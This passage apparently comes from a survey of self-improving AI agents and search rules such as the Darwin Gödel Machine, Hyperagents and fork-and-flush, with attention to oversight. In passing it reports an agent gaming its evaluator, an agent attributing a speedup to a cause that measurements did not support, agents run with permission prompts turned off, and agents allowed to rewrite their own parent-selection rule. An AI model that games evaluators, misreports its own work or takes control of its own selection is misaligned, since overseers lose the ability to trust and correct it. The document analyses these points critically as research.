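Virk and colleagues compared SwarmResearch with two other systems on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. SwarmResearch won 10 tasks, tied 2 and lost 3 against CORAL, in which four agents share their notes. They count 13 wins and a tie against EvoX, which evolves both programs and its strategy for choosing parents. Their published scores show only 12 wins, because EvoX led by 2,010 points to 1,992 on a box-stacking problem.

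Each system ran only once per task, so the small differences could be luck. SwarmResearch and CORAL each had $50 per task, while EvoX used $23.50 on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of keeping weaker versions, because SwarmResearch also differs from its rivals in how it shares information.

A smaller experiment comes closer to answering this question. The coordinating agent could only choose which version each new agent started from, and could not suggest ideas. Over three runs per task, this setup beat the best fixed schedule of parallel and successive agents on 4 of 5 tasks. But the coordinator was a stronger model than the agents it directed, and the experiment didn't record how often the coordinator chose a lower-scoring version over the best one.

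The value of variety probably depends on the task. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) tested another program-writing system with one initial direction instead of several. Averaged over three runs, its score was 7.7% lower on a signal-processing task but nearly unchanged on a circle-packing task.

Virk and colleagues also used SwarmResearch to speed up a language model's text generation. Its final program was 4.58 times as fast as ordinary generation, compared with 1.80 times for Karpathy's keep-or-revert loop and 2.26 times for CORAL. The most effective change was to process several texts at once. The 23rd agent to finish introduced this change on a new branch from the original program, after other agents had spent a long time developing different approaches. Neither of the other two systems found it, although existing software already used it.

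The speeds make the result look better than it is. SwarmResearch spent about 11 hours analyzing the problem and then another 11 writing solutions, while the other two had about 12 hours in total. The task was to preserve accuracy, but SwarmResearch's accuracy on the test questions fell from 65.8% to 60.6%, while Karpathy's loop lost none.

SwarmResearch gives an overseer useful records. Agents log each saved version's score and keep a file of findings, which must contain only facts and no suggestions about what to try next. The records have gaps, because an optimizer removes its failed versions from the branch and may not describe them in the file. Separate branches also don't restrain the agents. The published commands start each agent with permission prompts switched off, and only written instructions tell it to stay within its own files.

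The agents' explanations also need checking. One agent changed how the program decided which draft words to accept, got a faster run, and attributed the speedup to the program accepting more of them. The researchers measured the acceptance rate and repeated the test with other random seeds, and the results did not support this explanation. They warn that careful review takes a lot of effort because the system produces ideas and experiments so quickly.

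With only brief instructions, the Shepherd ended up putting all its agents on the leading approach, so Virk and colleagues had to tell it explicitly to keep several approaches going.

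## What happened when coding agents built on lower-scoring versions of themselves?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the Darwin version tests each change on programming tasks instead. A regression is riskier here than in the running example, because the weaker agent also has to write its own successor.

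Each agent is a language model plus a program that contains its instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. The search changes only the program. In the main experiment the model was always Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The search repeats these steps:

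1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code. The copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, and discard it if it can no longer edit code.
5. Test the remaining children on 50 more tasks. If a child passes over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, test it on another 140.
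6. Add the child to the archive with its score and return to step 1.

The archive keeps every child agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. MAP-Elites, by contrast, would drop the weaker of two similar candidates.

Whether the search builds on a weak agent depends on step 1. Each agent gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The score is the share of tasks passed, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favors high scores, and the second favors agents that the search has not tried much. In a made-up archive of three agents, the chances would be:

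| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

If the best agent had no children yet, its chance of being selected would be 61%. The search therefore favors the strongest agent at first and shifts toward weaker ones as the strongest has more children. The formula doesn't include whether an agent scored below its parent, so an agent that did can still be selected, and no agent has to predict that its score will recover.

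### The gain and the two dips

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real reported problems in Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the best agent from a separate run passed 30.7% of all tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The improvements also held with a different language model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the first agent 19.0%.

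Two of the best agent's ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, but the search continued from them. If it had discarded every agent that scored below its parent, this lineage would have ended at iteration 4.

But that search might have reached an equally good agent without any drop in score, since the parents at both dips could have had other children. Chance may also explain part of the dips, because the models' answers vary from run to run and one task on a 60-task test is worth 1.7 points. Like Picbreeder's skull, this lineage was picked out afterwards, which leaves out every weak agent that the search built on without benefit.

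### Comparisons with simpler searches

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three altered versions, which is better evidence than one lineage.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always continue from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always continue from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full archive, but the first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

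The version that continued from its latest working agent had no archive. Each new agent replaced the one before, whatever its score, as long as it could still edit code, so the search could not return to an earlier agent. This was the least cautious of the four versions, and it gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. The result is good evidence for keeping old versions, and it counts against accepting lower scores unconditionally.

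A regression can also lead to further regressions when the agent writes its own code. Only 32.5% of the children in this version could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. The share was also 32.5% when the first agent wrote every change, which suggests that weak agents are worse at writing successors that work.

The version that always built on the best agent is the fairer comparison, because it works much like keep-or-revert. It achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both benchmarks. The remaining third is the strongest evidence in these experiments for sometimes building on an agent that isn't the best.

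That is still not quite the same as accepting a regression, because an agent can score below the incumbent but above its own parent, and the full system could build on many such agents. The full system also spread its attempts over several parents, which protects a search from relying on one agent that got a lucky score. A cleaner test would keep the archive and exclude only children that score below their parents, but none of the four versions does this.

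The size of the gap is uncertain too. On Polyglot, the difference between 38.0% and 30.0% is four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result seems stable, but the greedy version has only one reported score on each benchmark.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's own score to guess whether its descendants will be good. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked this guess and proposed a different one. They borrowed the biological term *clade*, which means an ancestor together with all its descendants. What the search would ideally know is how good the best agent in each clade will be when the budget runs out. Since nobody can know this in advance, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a clade's promise from the tests its members have taken so far:

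estimate(a) = tests passed in the clade of a / all tests taken in the clade of a

Suppose agents A and B have two children each:

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | first agent | 30 of 60 |
| A1 | A | 26 of 60 |
| A2 | A | 3 of 10 |
| B | first agent | 24 of 60 |
| B1 | B | 33 of 60 |
| B2 | B | 8 of 10 |

A's own score is higher than B's, 50% to 40%. But A's clade has passed 59 of 130 tests (45%), while B's has passed 65 of 130 (50%). B ranks higher on the new measure because its children scored better than it did, while A's children scored worse than A. B1 affects the estimate more than B2 because it has taken more tests.

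The search draws a random number for each agent, usually close to the agent's estimate, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few tests, so the search sometimes picks a little-tested agent over one with a higher estimate. The draws vary less as the budget runs out. The search also assigns tests one at a time and tends to give them to agents that are doing well, so a poor agent gets few tests.

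This extra testing of good agents partly corrects a weakness in the estimate. The search needs a prediction of how good the best descendant will be, but the estimate is an average, so a clade with one excellent descendant and twenty bad ones could be rated poorly.

### How well do scores predict descendants?

Wang and colleagues compared the measures by taking the finished tree from each system and recording the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then calculated the correlation between each system's guide and this score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The guide was the agent's own score for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best agent.

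The researchers removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant from the clade estimate, because the estimate would otherwise include the result it was supposed to predict. In the example, B's best descendant is B2, which scored 80%. Removing these results leaves only B1, so the prediction for B is 33 out of 60, or 55%.

The weighted correlations give more weight to agents whose predictions used more tests. The 60 SWE-bench tasks are those from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first two test stages.

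| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's present score is a weak but positive predictor of how well its descendants perform. Squaring the weighted correlations shows that a straight-line prediction from present scores would account for between 8% and 20% of the variation in descendants' performance. A weak agent can therefore still have strong descendants. But an overseer who knew only the scores should prefer the higher-scoring agent. In the running example, that is the version that scored 70, not the one that scored 62.

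The true relationship could be somewhat stronger than the measured one. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly modified their better agents, so few very weak agents had any descendants to measure. Correlations tend to shrink when the data cover only part of the range of scores.

The clade estimate did better in every column, although its lead on SWE-bench is much smaller without the weighting. The comparison is also uneven because each system's correlation comes from that system's own tree, so the three guides were tested on different sets of agents.

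A more basic limit is that the estimate can't inform a decision about whether to accept a regression until the agent has descendants. Before A and B had any children, their clades contained only themselves, so their estimates were the same as their scores, 50% and 40%, and A would have ranked higher. Good results from B1 and B2 can support further work on B, but the decision to create B1 and B2 has to be made on other grounds. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that decision comes from the random draws. For the version that scored 62, it would have to come from something like the timing measurement.

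The first few descendants can be expensive to test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers spent about $350 testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. Early results can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tests and then did much worse, partly because easy tasks finish sooner and are recorded first. An early run of good results from B2 would therefore be weak evidence.

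### Did the better guide find better agents?

In a direct comparison, three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. They used newer models than the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, so their scores can't be compared with the earlier 50.0%.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
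| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine came first on both benchmarks, but it beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only about two tasks on each. It had a larger advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, partly because it could test and modify agents in parallel.

The comparison with SICA also provides a second test of greedy search. The Darwin Gödel Machine beat SICA by 1.7 points on Polyglot, or about one task, whereas it had beaten its own greedy version by 8 points in the earlier experiment. Its 3.3-point lead on SWE-bench is harder to interpret because SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 of its 800 tests. SICA also tests every new agent on the full set of tasks, so its budget allows far fewer agents. It still finished close behind, so the benefit of building on agents other than the best may be smaller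 than the first experiment suggested.

### Learning from weaker versions without building on them

A weaker agent can also help without becoming a parent. In the earlier systems, each change responds to one agent's failure on one task. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. In one, an agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks, so it can look for a shared weakness. In the other, it sees how an agent from a different lineage handled the same task.

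In the second comparison, if one agent solved the task and the other failed, the failing agent studies the successful attempt and changes its own code. The successful agent may be worse overall. Suppose the version that scored 50% fails a task that an archived 40% version can do. The 50% version can learn the missing technique, and the search can continue from its code without accepting a regression.

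Liu and colleagues gave their system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine the same language model, 200 tests and 24 modifications each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent passed 68.3%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 78.3%. The gap was much wider on the Polyglot subset, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot score was 74.6% without comparisons between lineages and 79.7% without comparisons between tasks.

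These differences are large but come from few runs. They show that an archive's old test records are useful, but not how much of that benefit came from lower-scoring agents. The system also chooses parents the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so it may still build on weak ones. The paper's mathematical model can't settle this question, because in the model every corrected fault leaves the score the same or higher, so an agent never has to score lower before it can improve.

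The researchers also took the agents that each system had developed on Polyglot and tried them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. The starting agent passed 16.7%, the Mendel agent 26.7%, and the Huxley agent only 13.3%, despite having gained 27 points on Polyglot. What counts as a regression therefore depends on the evaluator, and even a steady rise in score needs care because an agent can improve on one evaluator while getting slightly worse on another.

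### Who decides which version to build on?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its tools, its instructions and the way it solves problems, but not the archive or the formula that chooses parents. An agent that damages itself therefore can't delete its better ancestors or force the search to continue from its own code. The overseer can also trace each agent's ancestors and calculate the chance that the search would pick it.

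These limits would matter even if every agent were honest. An agent that has become worse at programming may also have become worse at judging its own work, so it shouldn't decide whether to keep itself. The limits matter more if an agent games its evaluator, as one did in a side experiment on made-up tool use. Zhang and colleagues, however, explain the fixed archive and selection rule as a way to save computation, and suggest letting agents modify both in future.

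In the original system, the step that diagnosed failures and proposed improvements was also fixed. A follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), made that step part of the code that agents can rewrite, so an agent can change how it looks for improvements as well as how it does its tasks. In the main experiments, agents still could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of iterations or the choice of parents. This time the stated reasons for the restrictions included safety and preventing agents from gaming the evaluation.

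The new system did about as well on Polyglot as the original. It also worked on tasks other than programming, where the researchers again compared it with a version without an archive, in which each new agent replaced the last. They ran each version five times. The median accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers was 71% with the archive and 0% without it. The starting agent also scored 0%, simply because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so that gap is less dramatic than it looks. In designing rewards to train a simulated robot, the median score was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it. As before, the version without an archive couldn't return to an earlier agent after a bad change, so the comparison supports archives but doesn't show how much regressions help.

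Some agents began tracking regressions themselves. One wrote a tool for recording scores and a memory file for later versions. The agent noted in the file that accuracy at predicting paper decisions had dropped from 61% in generation 64 to 52% in generation 66, which accepted 94% of the papers. It attributed the drop to an overcorrection in generation 65, and the next change made the criteria stricter. An overseer can verify the scores in a note like this because the agent doesn't control the evaluator. The note also gives the overseer an explanation to check, though it is only the agent's own account.

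In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In all five runs, the agents soon invented rules that balanced choosing high-scoring agents with choosing little-explored ones. Some added a rule to explore more when scores stopped changing. The average test score across the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own formula. None of these differences was statistically significant.

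Handing over this control therefore has no proven benefit, and it clearly weakens oversight. In that experiment, the newest agent in the archive chose the next parents, and an agent could enter the archive without scoring well. So a version that had just regressed could decide whether the search would continue from it.

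## Do language-model research agents need to accept lower scores?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents, but the search might have done as well without accepting those lower scores. Simulated annealing relies on accepting lower scores because it makes small random changes. A language model reads the program, the error messages and the earlier results before it proposes a change, so it may reach a better design without submitting the worse versions in between.

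### Keep-or-revert against annealing

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) tested this by giving the same agent different acceptance rules. "Greedy" is another name for keep-or-revert. In one task, the agent wrote rules for telling malignant breast tumors from benign ones. Averaged over three runs each, keep-or-revert reached an accuracy of 0.959 in 3.3 rounds, and annealing reached 0.941 in 6.7. In the other task, the agent tuned a program that predicts which people in a census have high incomes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, keep-or-revert scored 0.9314 after about 13 evaluations, and annealing scored 0.9313 after about 28.

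Li's explanation is that a language model's proposals cluster in a small region of conventional solutions. If that region contains only one local optimum, both rules lead the agent to it, and annealing just takes longer. The income task fits this account, because under either rule the agent settled on decision trees five to seven levels deep, with similar values for other important settings.

The experiment gave annealing little chance to work, however. Li set the starting temperature so that the search would accept a typical drop with probability 0.85, then multiplied the temperature by 0.7 every round. By the tenth round, the probability for the same drop was about 0.02. Kirkpatrick used a few hundred trial changes to choose a starting temperature, while these runs had only ten rounds to explore, recover and settle. In the income task, annealing also accepted few lower scores, so the two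 rules often led to the same decisions. The few regressions it accepted were mostly harmful.

The results are also imprecise. Li estimates that three runs per condition can't detect differences below about 0.005, so a gap of 0.0001 doesn't support any conclusion. The tumor gap is larger but amounts to two of the 114 test cases. The three tuning tasks had only 8 to 16 settings each, and the model may have remembered good values from its training data.

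Results on one of those tasks suggest that keep-or-revert can get stuck even on a small problem. Li ran keep-or-revert three times to tune an image classifier that started at an accuracy of 0.845. Two runs reached the same settings and scored 0.858. The third kept a different training method and finished at 0.841. Li didn't try annealing on this task, so it's unclear whether it would have improved the third run's score.

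Accepting lower scores also can't help an agent reach a solution that it never proposes. On the income task, Li tried CMA-ES, a conventional optimizer that draws random guesses from a region, then moves and reshapes the region toward the better ones. It found unusual settings, with deeper trees, that tied the best keep-or-revert run at 0.9317. None of the agents found those settings, whether they used keep-or-revert, annealing or three parallel searches with different instructions. The agent's conventional settings were just as good here, but they might not be on a less familiar problem.

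### When the best solution is isolated

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about writing fast code for particular hardware, but it also tests three language models on such problems, using unknown mathematical functions. The models had 50 guesses to find the lowest point, and they saw only the allowed range of each input and the results of their earlier guesses.

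On 100 functions with many local optima, the three models beat CMA-ES by an average of 82 to 18. On another 100 problems, built from equations in physics, the good solutions were isolated and the models lost by 40 to 60. Their guesses covered about 22% of the space in the physics problems, while those of CMA-ES covered 71%. Going straight for the nearest adequate solution works well when there are many, but it uses up guesses in the wrong place when there is only one and it is far away.

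This experiment had no acceptance rule, so the models could guess anywhere at any time, but they stayed near their best result. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues showed the models ten random points and asked for more guesses. The next guess was always closest to the best point so far, even when the prompt asked for a method that balances exploring with refining. Since the models didn't try distant points when they were free to, permission to accept lower scores would probably not have changed much.

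Forcing them to explore had mixed results. A hybrid called Centaur, in which the model can override proposals from CMA-ES, beat the model alone by 67 to 33 on the physics problems. A tree search that spread the model's guesses over 96% of the space lost to the model alone, 46 to 54, because it rarely followed up on what it found.

Real research problems usually come with more clues than an anonymous function, so these results may exaggerate the weakness. But the team saw a similar pattern in code. On small GPU programs with unusual input sizes, the conventional tuning tool MetaSchedule beat the language-model agent in about 70% of cases. An agent's first ideas are less reliable when the problem is unlike those it saw in training.

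### Does the rule make agents cautious?

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, put more of the blame on the keep-or-revert rule. They had one agent design an image-recognition network over ten weeks and about a hundred experiments. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the total gain on the first benchmark, and a plateau of several dozen experiments followed. The agent mostly proposed small, safe changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to the rule, which rewards only immediate improvement, and partly to the agent's caution after bold ideas had failed.

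Safdar and Saadeldin did only one run and didn't test another rule, so they can't separate these causes. The models in Redko's experiment were cautious even without a rule, which suggests that a looser rule would remove only part of the caution. Safdar and Saadeldin propose testing separate branches and a reserved budget for bold ideas.

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the version histories of 430 human entries in seven data-science competitions and had two agent systems work on the same problems. One of them, OpenAI's Codex, edits a single working copy and can continue after a lower score. It could already recover from a drop in score, and did so more often than the top human competitors.

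The agents almost never went back to an approach they had abandoned. The top humans did so on 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns led to a better score than that of the version they went back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and the other system, MLEvolve, never did. MLEvolve changed direction in 58% of its edits, compared with 25% for humans and 9% for Codex, but the gains and losses that followed cancelled out.

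The people had weeks and the agents had twelve hours with a small model, so the comparison can't show that returning caused the better scores. But it suggests that agents may need more help leaving their current line of work than tolerating a low score within it.

### Fork-and-flush

Cai and colleagues, who found that each run tends to stay in one "idea basin", devised a way to force such a departure. Fork-and-flush works like this:

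1. Start four agents from nothing and give each about 6% of the total budget. The one with the best score becomes the leader, and the search discards the rest.
2. Let the leader work alone until the search has used a third of the budget.
3. Make four copies of the leader's files. Start a new agent on each copy with an empty conversation, so it inherits the work but not the reasoning behind it. (This is the "flush".)
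4. Give each branch another 6% of the budget, then make the best one the new leader.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 when the search has used two thirds of the budget, and let the last leader finish.

The researchers tested the method on 13 tasks, including packing shapes, breaking codes and locating the source of groundwater pollution. They compared it with one long run and with the best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget. To combine results across tasks, they rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1. They then tested the method's two parts separately on 11 of the tasks.

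| Method | Average, 13 tasks | Average, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four separate runs | 0.54 | not included |
| Empty the conversation, no branches | not tested | 0.55 |
| Branches that keep the conversation | not tested | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Each part helps on its own, and the combination helps more. Emptying the conversation helps even though it changes neither the files nor the acceptance rule. An agent that rereads its own earlier arguments seems to keep returning to the same ideas. In one run of the shape-packing task, three of the four new branches stayed close to the leader's approach. The fourth switched to a different approach in its first submission, and that run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for the single runs.

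Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a codebreaking task, where one long run solved about 155 of 200 puzzles and fork-and-flush solved about 145. The two partial versions also did worse than the single run there, so uninterrupted work may be better for some problems. Over three rounds, the method also uses about 54% of its budget on branches it throws away.

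Fork-and-flush lets a branch's score fall for a while but always keeps the best program found so far. Suppose four branches start from the data-processing program that scores 70. One restructures the code, falls to 62, and keeps working. Nobody has to approve the drop or trust a forecast that the score will recover, because the search compares the branches only when they have used up their budgets. If that branch has reached 78 by then, it can become the leader. If it has reached only 66, the search still has the program that scored 70. The drawback is that a sound plan needing 10% of the budget will look like a failure if judged at 6%.

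Cai and colleagues also came close to testing whether agents need permission to accept lower scores. In each later round, they told only two of the four branches to choose a different approach, adding that the result could "get worse before it gets better". Those branches won 81 of 178 rounds (46%), compared with the half expected by chance. A large benefit from the instruction is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit or harm is still possible.

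The result suggests that once an agent has its own budget and a fresh start, telling it that a temporary drop in score is acceptable adds little. It doesn't show that such drops are useless for reaching better scores, because the uninstructed branches were also free to submit worse versions, and we can't tell from the comparison how often either group did.

### Giving a new direction its own baseline

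*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explicitly allows a regression but limits it. Its agents start every session with an empty conversation, and an ordinary program stores all the candidates and scores. One agent, the Advisor, reads a summary of the results and assigns experiments to three others, the Workers.

When the Advisor gives a Worker a new direction, the Worker starts from the best candidate found so far. Its first version that runs successfully becomes its own baseline, even if it scores lower than that candidate. The Worker then keeps only improvements on that baseline. In the running example, a Worker starts from the 70, restructures the code and gets a 62. It can then move up to 65 and 68, but it can't go from 65 to 60. The stored 70 remains the best result. Each new direction therefore allows only one drop, and a plan that needs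 a second drop halfway through will fail.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues compared their system with three others at speeding up a small program for a simulated processor. Over three runs each, their system cut the program to an average of 1,112 processor cycles, and SwarmResearch, the best of the others, cut it to 1,276. On four large programming tasks, with one run each, their system trailed its best rival after a quarter of the budget and led at the end. We would expect this pattern if early losses lead to later gains. But the researchers did not test their system without the rule that allows a lower baseline, so the advantage may come entirely from other features, such as the Advisor's assignments.

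*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (Yang and Cao, 2026) compared four search methods on 12 program-optimization tasks, with 500 evaluations per run and three runs per task, and found that the best method depends on the task. Keep-or-revert worked well where small refinements were reliable, and it reached the highest final score on an encryption task. On tasks where edits often crashed the program, an evolutionary search did best because it kept a varied population to fall back on. Beam search, which builds on a limited number of the current best candidates, often improved scores fastest at the start.

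Since nobody knows in advance which method a task will favor, Yang and Cao designed one that adapts. "Fluid" search runs up to 64 keep-or-revert chains and gives the next evaluation to the available chain with the highest priority:

priority = r + q + ½ × √(ln(n + 1) / (m + 1))

Here r is the share of the chain's last five evaluations that improved it, and q is the chain's best score divided by the best score in the whole search. The total number of evaluations in the search is n, and the number for this chain is m. The last term favors chains that the search has rarely tried.

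Suppose the chain with the score of 70 has had 100 evaluations, and none of the last five helped. Another chain has a score of 62 after 10 evaluations, and two of its last five helped. Their priorities are about 1.11 and 1.61, so the lower-scoring chain gets the next evaluation. The rule relies on that chain's measured progress and needs no forecast that it will reach 78. The rule does little for a version that has just dropped to 62 and has no record of improvement yet.

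Fluid search does allow one kind of regression. If an edit crashes the program, the chain can keep working on the broken version for a few steps, guided by the error message. Yang and Cao measured each method by its best score so far, averaged over the whole run, as a share of the highest score anyone reached on the task. Fluid search scored 0.780 and beam search, the best fixed method, scored 0.718. Choosing the best fixed method for each task in hindsight would have scored 0.784. The comparison probably slightly overstates fluid search's advantage, because Yang and Cao designed it after seeing how the other methods did on the same tasks. The comparison also doesn't show how much tolerating crashes contributed to fluid search's score.

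### Research without a score

All these systems have an evaluator that can detect when a detour has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked at what agents do without one. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and $3,000 each for model use, plus money for computing. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original authors without seeing their answer. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and both grades meant rejection.

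The agents committed to weak approaches early. In a project on the personas of language models, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods, but stopped after five hours, once the first method had shown some basic positive results. In the other project, the agent had to detect when the data given to a prediction model had changed. It tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. It spent the remaining time on a paper arguing that such a detector couldn't work.

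These agents abandoned promising ideas after one poor result, as a strict keep-or-revert search would, but then stuck with a poor approach through repeated bad reviews from an AI reviewer, adding caveats instead of starting again. They could have started helper agents with no conversation history to try something else, but rarely did. An agent that misjudges both when to give up and when to persist is a poor judge of whether it should be allowed to continue from a lower score.

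Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them toward reporting a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues reran one project with a different model and agent system and saw many of the same failures. Some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they warn that this may have affected how they read the logs. Kapoor and Narayanan call the findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), and stronger models have come out since.

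### When is the agent's request plausible?

A request to build on a lower-scoring version is hard to justify on a familiar problem unless the agent has to test the change in parts. A model that knows the standard solution can often write all of it at once, and Li's agents made most of their gains in a single round. The request is more plausible if the problem is unusual enough that the model's first ideas are unreliable.

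The worse version should also contain something that would take a lot of work to recreate. If the agent spent twelve experiments getting the blocks to produce correct answers, starting over would waste that work. If the version that scored 62 contains only an idea that fits in a sentence, such as "group the records so that several cores can share them", a fresh branch from the version that scored 70 can use the idea just as well. That branch may also drop to about 62 before it improves, or it may find a shorter route. A new agent with an empty conversation is also less likely to repeat the reasoning that got the old one stuck.

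Even with a good reason to continue from the 62, the overseer need not abandon the 70. The overseer could split twenty experiments evenly between the agent that wants to continue and a new agent that starts from the 70 and receives the timing measurements but not the plan. If the new agent reaches 78 without submitting anything below 70, the regression was unnecessary. But if the block design takes all twenty experiments, an even split will stop it halfway, and the overseer will have to choose between the two agents.

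## What if the evaluator is at fault?

Dividing experiments between the versions that scored 70 and 62 makes sense only if the evaluator scored both correctly. Random noise may have raised one score or lowered the other. The score may be an average that hides damage to something important. Or the 70 may come partly from an exploit, a way of scoring well without doing the job better. Each of these faults can make a good change look like a regression.

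### Noise

A timing test gives a slightly different result each time, partly because other programs compete for the machine. Suppose the scores of one unchanged version have a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two thirds of them fall within 3 points of their average. Averaging several runs gives a steadier number. The typical error that remains is the *standard error*:

standard error = s / √n

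where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. For the difference between two versions, the standard error is √(a² + b²), where a and b are the standard errors of the two versions.

With one run each, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The drop from 70 to 62 is 1.9 standard errors, slightly less than the two that researchers often require before they call a difference real. Suppose the overseer now runs each version nine more times, and those runs average 67 and 63. Each average has a standard error of 1 point, and their difference has a standard error of about 1.4. The restructured program is almost certainly slower, but by about 4 points rather than 8.

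Evaluators that count passed tasks are noisy too. If an agent passes 40% of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), which is 6.3 percentage points for 60 tasks and 3.5 for 200. This assumes randomly chosen tasks; repeating the same tasks usually gives a smaller error. Zhang and colleagues gave the leading agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine extra tasks because of this kind of noise.

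### Lucky incumbents

On retesting, the restructured version's score changed by only a point, but the incumbent's fell by three because the search had picked it for its high score. Suppose the agent's last four tweaks made no difference, so all four versions have a true score of 67. The highest of four noisy scores is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the true score, or about 70 here. Keep-or-revert selects that version and records the 70. With sixteen equal versions, the highest score would average about 72. A second test is no more likely to be lucky than unlucky, so the selected version's score tends to fall, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

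If the current best version got a lucky score, later candidates look worse by comparison than they are. An equally good version will usually look like a regression, and a slightly better one may too. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect "lock-in", although their experiments don't establish how many real improvements it blocks.

Experiments have measured how much the score is inflated. Language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic, and a keep-or-revert loop scored every rewrite on the same small set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions that the loop had never used. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Another test used a newer model and an initial instruction that was already good. With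 16 questions, the loop's score rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on the unused questions fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed the same on the other.

Agents that carry out longer tasks have the same problem. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied two methods for improving an agent's written instructions, using a benchmark of command-line tasks. They took every version from eight runs of each method and tested it eight more times per task. The runs had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 3.2. The runs had therefore been accepting regressions unnoticed, despite a rule meant to prevent them.

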